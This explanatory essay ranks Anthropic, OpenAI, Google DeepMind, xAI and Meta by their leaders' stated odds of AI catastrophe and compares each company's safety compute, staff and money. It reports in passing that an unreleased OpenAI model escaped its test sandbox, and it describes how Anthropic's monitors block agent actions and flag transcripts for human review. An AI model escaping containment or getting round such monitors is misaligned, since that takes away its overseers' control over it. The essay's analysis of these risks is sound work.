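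Anthropic's position on a pause follows the same logic. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI said democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should make the rules.

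In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company staff, more than 1,200 signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A leader gives up nothing by making a conditional offer like this until others accept it, so the offer is weak evidence that the leader means it. It would become better evidence if the other companies agreed and the leader then had to stop.

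The companies reached one joint agreement that autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Despite support for pacing, they had not yet promised to slow down. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

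### Whether slowing down alone backfires

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three labs through a dangerous period of AI development. The period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, with better odds for labs that finish earlier. In the main scenario, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

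When one lab in the model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule imposing the same restraint on all three would lower it to 6%, so the lab acting alone achieves only 27% of the possible improvement. Restraint by one lab lowers the risk here but raised it in the earlier example, because Gan's labs are equally dangerous, while the leader in that example thought the rival was more dangerous.

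What keeps Gan's labs racing is mainly the prize. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces *H* by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much finishing early helps a lab win, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers, the total is about 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from the prize. If the labs jointly chose a single speed, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025.

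Gan's leaders could therefore sincerely expect a 75% chance of catastrophe and race anyway. This supports the third view, but it doesn't make the leaders look good, because they are racing to win the market rather than to keep a careless rival from getting there first.

Gan assumes that the labs put half their computing power into capability research and then works out how strong the competition must be to explain it, so the model does not prove that the prize is this powerful in reality. When the odds of catastrophe are 25%, the prize has to contribute only about 0.01. A leader who sincerely sees more danger must have a stronger desire to win for the racing to make sense.

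Gan's formulas also suggest that a modest move towards safety would set a lab back much less than the example assumed. If a lab cut capability research from 50% to 45% of its computing power, it would finish about 0.6 months later. Against one equally matched rival, its chance of winning the market would fall from 50% to about 49%. A six-week delay would lower that chance to about 47%, and a delay of about 11 months would lower it to 30%. These figures are for winning the market, and a few weeks could matter much more in a close race to finish first.

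### Taking the computing power from customers

So far the extra computing power for safety has come out of capability research. A lab could instead take it from what it uses to serve paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources.

This second model has one lab, which starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. A regulator divides the computing power among these uses to minimize the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than a year late.

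If customers give up a constant share of computing power, safety can rise from 5% to 14.8% of the total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using most of the extra computing power early lowers the chance further, because early findings reduce all the danger that follows and customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak. In the best plan of this kind that Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of the total and is back to 5% by the middle of the capability range, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. When the chance starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

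Capability research keeps its full share, so no advance is delayed. A leader who feared losing the lead could protect it by selling less. However, the lab in the model has no shareholders and receives new chips regardless of what it earns. A real company that turned customers away would lose some of them to rivals and have less money for chips later, so it might still fall behind, though more slowly.

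Gan also works out when capability research should give up some of the computing power for extra safety work. Slowing research delays the day when it is finished and its chips become available to customers. The loss from that delay is greater if customers could use more of the chips. If they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the research is done, the computing power for extra safety work should come only from customers. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

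This threshold is the same whether the odds of catastrophe are 75% or 25%. When the odds are higher, the danger that each source can remove grows by the same proportion, and what customers lose does not change. Other assumptions move the threshold, especially the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the company should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research.

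A leader's odds therefore don't help decide where the computing power should come from, but they should affect how much the leader is willing to give up. The same loss to customers removes 24 percentage points of risk when the odds start at 75% and 11 when they start at 25%, so a more worried leader has good reason to give up more. Gan's model cannot show how much more, because its regulator has a fixed limit on what customers may lose. Scarce talent and diminishing returns might also hold spending down. A company can hire only the safety researchers it can find, and in Gan's model doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

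### Whose odds reach the budget

A leader's willingness to pay for safety matters only if the leader controls the money. Suppose a $500 million safety programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. Someone who puts that risk at 20% would expect the programme to lower it by two percentage points, while someone who puts it at 2% would expect a reduction of only 0.2 points. If Hassabis believed the risk was 20% and Alphabet's management believed it was 2%, Alphabet might refuse a programme that Hassabis considered a bargain. Google DeepMind's budget would then reflect management's estimate, even though the public would associate the lab with Hassabis's.

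Hassabis probably has more say over how Google DeepMind divides its computing power than over how much it gets. The share that goes to safety is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than the total amount that does. Even the share is imperfect evidence, because Alphabet can allocate chips on the understanding that they will be used on models for Google's products.

At Anthropic, Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe can influence safety spending more directly. The Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure that the safety policy has enough resources, and makes the final decision on most risk reports jointly with Amodei.

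If xAI does little safety work, Musk cannot blame a parent company or a sceptical board. Competition would also be a weak excuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI face much the same competition and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded both well above xAI.

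## What each company's leaders have said about the odds

Of the five leaders, only Amodei and Musk have given a numerical probability of catastrophe. Altman and Hassabis have described the odds only in words, and Zuckerberg has mostly avoided the question. The top of the ranking is therefore fairly easy to work out, but the middle is hard because it is unclear whether Altman's "very low" means a lower probability than Hassabis's "non-zero".

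In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and two of xAI's co-founders signed it. The institute does not list Musk or anyone from Meta as a signatory. The statement is the nearest thing to a common test of the leaders' views, but it gives no probability, so someone could sign it whether they thought the odds were 1% or 50%.

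### Anthropic

Amodei's best-known estimate is a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It dates back at least to October 2023, when he gave it on the technology podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*. He gave no time frame for the estimate, which covered outcomes including AI models acting against people, governments misusing the models, AI provoking conflict between countries, and society failing to cope.

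Amodei gave a single figure two years later, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". This leaves no chance of a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely.

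Moving from a range to its top end may not reflect growing alarm. Axios noted that Amodei had used the 25% figure before, and journalists still quote both versions. On September 9, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the 25% figure, while an explainer that Axios published the same day gave the range. Three days later, Shontell (2026) also gave the range in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

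Since then Amodei has described the danger in more detail but has not revised his 25% estimate. In his January 2026 essay he warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, although he also called the odds good if people acted decisively. In September he said the AI takeover of the internet that he feared could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. He gave no probability for such a takeover, which would fall far short of killing everyone. His 25% estimate is more than a year old and predates the evidence that made him call for a slowdown.

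Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, was more precise in a reply on X to Coxon's resignation post on September 8, 2026. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put his own estimate of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only extinction, while Amodei's 25% covers any outcome in which things go really, really badly. Hubinger must therefore put Amodei's broader event above 10% too, and probably well above it, so his lower figure doesn't mean he is less worried. It is impossible to tell whether the two men agree, because Amodei might think extinction makes up most of his 25% or hardly any of it.

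Others at Anthropic have given widely different estimates. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, gave a range of 0% to 10% in July 2025. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, said 10% to 90% in July 2023, when he still worked at OpenAI. Because estimates within the company vary this much, "Anthropic's p(doom)" can only sensibly mean Amodei's.

### OpenAI

Altman's stated odds have fallen further than anyone else's. In 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute, he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. Taken literally, that is a probability above 50%, higher than anything Amodei or Musk has said. But he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he was at least half joking.

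In 2023 Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. Both remarks concern how bad the outcome could be rather than how likely it is. By 2025 he expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". That October, on a podcast with the German publisher Mathias Döpfner, he said only that his p(doom) was big enough to take seriously.

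Sam Altman gave his clearest answer on July 30, 2026, when a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked him on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), Altman called the odds "very low" but refused to give a number or a range. He said anyone who could must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

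By September, Altman sounded more alarmed. He told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". On September 11, three days after Hubinger's post, he told Alyson Shontell, the editor of *Fortune*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. When asked whether the chance really was 10%, however, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), a Reuters story.

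Altman had not adopted Hubinger's figure, though the headline alone could suggest that he had. Nor did he take back "very low". "Unacceptable" is a judgement about what is at stake, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could use the same word.

A few days later, Altman wrote on X that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Humans could lose control of AI, or a single person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. Everyone might survive the second outcome, and possibly the first. His earlier answer of "very low" was about humanity being wiped out, so his odds of things going very badly could be a good deal higher.

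Other people connected with OpenAI have given much larger numbers. Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, joined its board and safety committee on September 9, 2026. On one day in April 2023, he gave estimates for two different events. He put the chance at about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and at about 20% that AI would take over. He gave no new figure when he joined the board, but Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die".

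Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for a few days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, had put his p(doom) at 5% to 50%.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, in a restructuring that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links to delayed models and several high-profile departures. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as a senior vice president (*Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Hassabis remains the lab's best-known voice on risk, and Kavukcuoglu doesn't seem to have offered odds of his own. But Hassabis's beliefs are now an even weaker guide to the lab's budget than they were when he was chief executive.

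Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has for years declined to put a number on the odds of catastrophe. On the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* in February 2024, he said the risk was not zero and was worth researching very carefully. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no p(doom) figure because giving one would imply a precision that nobody has. He went slightly further than before, though, calling the risk definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible.

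Strictly, a "non-zero" risk could be one in a million or 90%. But people rarely call a risk non-zero when they think it is 40%, so the word suggests a lower number, and "non-negligible" suggests that the risk isn't tiny.

Hassabis's other warnings have become more urgent, but he hasn't attached odds to them. In October 2023 he argued that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change and act without the same delay. The Future of Life Institute also quotes him calling deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". In July 2026 he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before human-level AI arrives, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. By October he was describing the recent hacks by AI agents as warning shots. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) reports his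 view that critical disruptions could follow soon unless security improves.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief scientist for human-level AI, did give figures in a 2011 question-and-answer session on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He said he didn't know the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, but guessed maybe 5%, maybe 50%. Some online lists of p(doom) figures wrongly date this to 2025, so a guess from before modern AI looks like a recent estimate.

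Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, has more power over the lab's resources than either of them. He told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", as Axios reported. These statements are consistent if he expects people to respond to the danger in time. Earlier that year, he had told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

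### xAI

Musk has warned about AI since 2014, when he called it humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told American senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", according to the Future of Life Institute. Hassabis has given the same answer, but Musk has also made other statements that distinguish his view from Hassabis's.

In March 2024, Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that there was some chance AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. The most-quoted estimate from the head of an AI company is therefore partly Hinton's wild guess. That October, at an investment summit in Saudi Arabia, Musk gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", which is a vaguer outcome than the end of humanity.

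Musk has since sounded more resigned than alarmed. After launching a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. When *The Economist* asked him a year later whether he still put the risk of AI destroying civilisation at 10% to 20%, he did not dispute the figure, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview.

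Three reports from September 2026 bring the record up to date:

- Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).
- At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk met the growing fears with a joke that we are all going to die anyway, as the Turkish broadcaster reported in TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.
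- In an interview with the state broadcaster China Media Group, he gave about 90% to a good outcome and 10% to a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian report.

Musk's newest figure, 10%, reached print through at least one translation, so the exact wording of the bad outcome is uncertain. It may not mean he thinks the risk has fallen, since 10% was always the bottom of his range. He has settled on that figure for now, while Amodei has settled on the top of his own range.

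Musk's numbers also leave out humans losing control to AI, which other people would count as doom. The Future of Life Institute records him saying in 2025 that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". He evidently thinks this is close to certain and doesn't regard it as doom, since he puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% or 90%. Altman gives humans losing control as the first of the two ways things could go very badly. If *doom* includes people surviving but no longer being in charge, Musk's stated odds are the highest of the five by a wide margin.

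### Meta

Zuckerberg has not stated the odds of catastrophe, either as a number or in words. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. By 2024 he was less dismissive. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that worrying about AI-designed biological weapons made a lot of sense, and that the prospect of an untrustworthy government or company getting the most powerful AI kept him up at night. He still classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks".

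In 2026 Zuckerberg began to argue with the other leaders directly. In July he said it was "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). His August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, grants that the challenges of superintelligence will probably be greater than any in living memory. But he writes that he is surprised AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom", and that he cannot understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

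Zuckerberg treats misaligned AI mainly as a product that customers won't buy. In a post on September 15, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have a strong incentive to fix the problem. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) places his view close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The argument makes sense for an agent that books the wrong flight, but it barely covers one that behaves well only until it no longer has to, which is the case that worries Hubinger and Hassabis.

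On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, broke with that tone. He wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving soon and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. His post came after an Anthropic employee announced a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes Wang as saying he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of AI a thousand times smarter than people.

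Wang gave no odds, but he seems to think losing control is more likely than not if the industry stays on the path to superintelligence. He thinks the industry can still choose a different path and calls it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. Zuckerberg has said nothing comparable.

Yann LeCun, formerly a scientist at Meta, was much more sceptical. In April 2024 he put his p(doom) below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping people out, and later that year he called worries about extinction "complete B.S." His more recent wording, reported by Axios, is milder. He says any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This leaves room for a higher figure than he used to give, since many people think nuclear war is far more probable than 0.01%. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, so his view no longer counts towards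 Meta's.

### Putting the five in order

The statements that matter most for the ranking are these.

| Company | Speaker | Date | Stated odds | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Anthropic | Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Anthropic | Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
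| OpenAI | Altman | July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| OpenAI | Christiano (now a director) | April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | July 2025 | Non-zero, probably non-negligible | Doom, undefined | None |
| Google DeepMind | Legg | 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction | One year after human-level AI |
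| Alphabet | Pichai | 2025 | "Pretty high" underlying risk | Doom, undefined | None |
| xAI | Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| xAI | Musk | September 2026 | About 10% | A bad outcome | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | August 2026 | None given | None | None |
| Meta | Wang | November 2026 | "Hard to imagine" keeping control | Loss of control of superintelligence | None |

This ranking is based on what each company's leader has said about the odds of catastrophe, with the most recent statement given more weight than older ones. From highest stated odds to lowest, the order is Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

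Anthropic's ranking above xAI on stated odds is fairly secure. Amodei's latest figure is 25% and Musk's is 10%, and the top of Amodei's older range is also higher than the top of Musk's. The doubt is about which events each figure covers. Amodei has never said how much of his 25% is extinction. His odds of extinction would exceed Musk's odds of AI ending humanity only if extinction made up more than 40% of that figure, or more than 80% if Musk's figure is 20% rather than 10%. So xAI could well come first in a ranking on extinction alone, and it would come first if losing control to AI counted as doom.

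OpenAI and Google DeepMind are much harder to separate. Google DeepMind ranks higher because Altman has called the risk very low, while Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. Pichai's "pretty high" also supports this order, which is relevant if Alphabet's management makes the real decisions. But Hassabis's phrase is a year older than Altman's, the two men weren't answering quite the same question, and Altman's warnings in September were at least as grave as anything Hassabis has said, so it would be reasonable to call it a tie. Swapping the two changes the rank correlation with safety effort by only 0.1 for each place that separates them in the effort ranking.

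Meta ranks last based on Zuckerberg's statements, and he is the obvious choice to represent the company because he controls it. Using Wang's statements instead would probably move Meta up to third, because his doubts about keeping control of AI are stronger than anything Altman or Hassabis has said about the likelihood of catastrophe.

Other substitutions affect the ranking more. Using Mann's figure for Anthropic would put the company behind xAI. Using Hubinger's would keep Anthropic ahead of Musk's latest figure of 10%, but less securely, because "more than 10%" could fall within or above Musk's older range of 10% to 20%. Using Christiano's figure for OpenAI and the midpoint of Legg's range for Google DeepMind would change the order to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, which has a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the order based on the five leaders. But neither man's figure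 is a good substitute, because Christiano gave his more than three years before joining OpenAI's board, and Legg's is fifteen years old.

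## Computing power, staff and money given to safety at each company

Of the five companies, only Anthropic seems to have published a figure for safety's share of its R&D compute, and it covers a single week. OpenAI promised its safety researchers a share of its compute in 2023, but people familiar with the team have since said it received little of what was promised. Outsiders know a little about the safety staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but almost nothing about the computing power or money those staff get.

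| Company | Computing power | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, by its own estimate | No known count | No known total |
| OpenAI | 20% promised to one team in 2023, 1–2% reportedly delivered; current share unknown | About 16 people in August 2024, by a former employee's count | No known total |
| Google DeepMind | No known figure | Main safety team grew by more than a third in 2023 and again in 2024; size unclear | No known total |
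| Meta | No known figure | Responsible AI team split up in 2023; current size unknown | No known total |
| xAI | No known figure | Reportedly two or three people for most of 2025 | No known total |

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that about 6% of the company's R&D compute went to safety between July 13 and July 20. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider can count chips and read usage logs, but can't easily check how much of a researcher's attention goes to safety.

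Anthropic calls the 6% estimate conservative because of what it leaves out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, the estimate excludes any work that made Anthropic's models both safer and more capable. It also excludes the computing power used by its safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests while customers use the models.

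Counting the classifiers alone could raise Anthropic's safety total by more than half. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40. If the split was the same in July 2026, then out of every 100 units of computing power, 60 went to research, including 3.6 to safety, and 40 went to serving customers. If classifiers used 5% of those 40 units, close to the share Amodei says the biological-weapons filters use in some models, they would add 2 units to the safety total, bringing it to 5.6.

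Press reports disagree about what a second figure in the release, about 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI itself carries out, which would mean that Anthropic's research agents devote twice as large a share of their computing power to safety as the company does overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven research for any purpose, in which case it would not measure safety work. Both reports give 6% as safety's overall share.

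A week is a short period over which to measure safety's share of R&D compute, because large training runs occupy huge numbers of chips for weeks or months and then stop. Suppose a lab has 100 units of R&D compute, with 6 used for safety and 50 for a large training run. If the run ends and the lab uses those 50 units to serve customers for two weeks, safety's share rises from 6% to 12%, even though the safety researchers have no more compute than before. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model could have had a similar effect on any measurement taken during that time.

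Anthropic also chose the week. Nothing suggests it picked a flattering one, but data from several weeks would remove the doubt. The July figure predates the events that made Amodei call for a slowdown, so it can't show whether his greater alarm changed the company's priorities. Anthropic says it hopes to keep publishing such data and would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

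No outside organisation has yet verified Anthropic's 6% figure. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify the measurements, with similar access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic published its method and encouraged other developers to release comparable figures.

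Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have accepted the invitation. Google DeepMind would first have to decide which of Alphabet's chips count as its own.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, published that month, reported that the team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and that OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of its computing resources. No other leading company had made as large a numerical promise.

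OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, within days of Sutskever and Leike resigning in May 2024. Fortune (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models.

According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. When the reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, a company representative seemed puzzled and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

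One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years, Quartz reported. Even if it meant 5% a year, 1% to 2% would be less than half of what the team was due.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date", so OpenAI could keep its word and still give the team a shrinking share of the total as it bought more chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 would have been about 7% of the total by July 2024 and less than 1% by July 2026.

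But growth doesn't explain how small the team's reported share was. Ten months at that pace would have reduced 20% to about 8%, which is still at least four times that share.

The refusals are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the promise, because each request for chips forced someone to choose between safety research and another use. But Fortune's sources were unnamed, and some may have lost an internal dispute. The figures also cover only one team, while other people at OpenAI were testing models for dangerous abilities and building safeguards. The company's total share for safety was probably higher than 1% to 2%, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

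After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In August 2026, the company said that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

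The 20% overhead is a percentage of the research OpenAI monitors, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6% does not show that OpenAI now devotes three times as much to safety. If OpenAI monitored all of its research, adding 20 units of monitoring for every 100 of research, monitoring would take about 17% of the combined total. If it monitored only a quarter of its research, monitoring would take about 5%. The monitoring would also partly serve to protect OpenAI's own business.

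Anthropic monitors its agents too. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to human reviewers. We can't tell which company spends more on monitoring its own AI until both publish the cost on the same basis.

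The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to give something up than the overhead is. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, although Amodei's stated odds of catastrophe are far higher than Altman's. But Anthropic's own models hadn't escaped, and it delayed a training run later in the year.

### Safety staff

Safety can account for a much larger share of a company's staff than of its computing power. Anthropic points out that safety research doesn't usually need as many chips as training a frontier model. Studying how a model reaches an answer may take a few chips for an afternoon, while training the next model may take tens of thousands for months.

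If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 150 of them on safety, and each of the others uses three times as many chips as a safety researcher, then safety has 15% of the researchers but only 5.6% of the R&D compute. Anthropic's 6% could therefore reflect either a large safety team or a small one whose members use a lot of chips.

None of the five companies seems to publish a regular count of its safety researchers alongside its total research staff. The available figures are old or second-hand.

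OpenAI's record is the best known because so many people have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of human-level AI, and that departures had reduced the number to about 16. His estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose leader states the highest odds of catastrophe, so Anthropic gained at least some of the safety staff OpenAI lost.

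OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. After disbanding its Superalignment team, it closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. That team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and reassigned its members.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team the month before. The team assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the change as part of a restructuring. OpenAI denies the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

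Even an undisputed closure of a safety team doesn't prove that a company is doing less safety work. The same people may continue the same research under a new manager, and safety researchers who sit beside the engineers building a model may influence it more than a separate team would. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for chips and object if the company refuses. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the loss of a few safety researchers after their team has been merged into others. Superalignment's two leaders had already resigned when the team was closed, so its closure is hard to explain as a routine reorganization.

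Google DeepMind's record looks steadier. Its AGI Safety and Alignment team, which handles most of its technical work on extreme risks, reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. That made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. The percentages don't show whether safety's share of staff rose, because the whole lab was also growing and in 2023 absorbed Google Brain, another Google research group.

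Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that built generative AI products. The team had worked mainly on problems such as bias and unfairness, so its closure had little to do with catastrophic risk. But the decision fits Zuckerberg's view that safety mostly means making a product that does what customers want.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that only two or three people had worked on AI safety at xAI for most of 2025. Even if xAI had just 100 researchers, that would be at most 3% of them. The same month, a former xAI employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" there.

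Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at the company. Some firms run safety this way, and a small team can rely on colleagues who take its concerns seriously. But nobody can check how much time those colleagues spend on safety, and research on whether a model is deceiving its developers needs specialists who work on little else. The report about 2025 predates SpaceX's purchase of xAI, so the team may have grown since. Nobody has blamed the team's size on a shortage of money, and SpaceX has had enough spare computing power to rent some to Anthropic.

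### Money

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts, as SpaceX and Anthropic did in their 2026 filings. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to divide that total by purpose. Any separate figure for safety would therefore be voluntary, and the company could choose what to count as safety. The totals for SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are even less helpful because they also cover research on rockets, phones and headsets.

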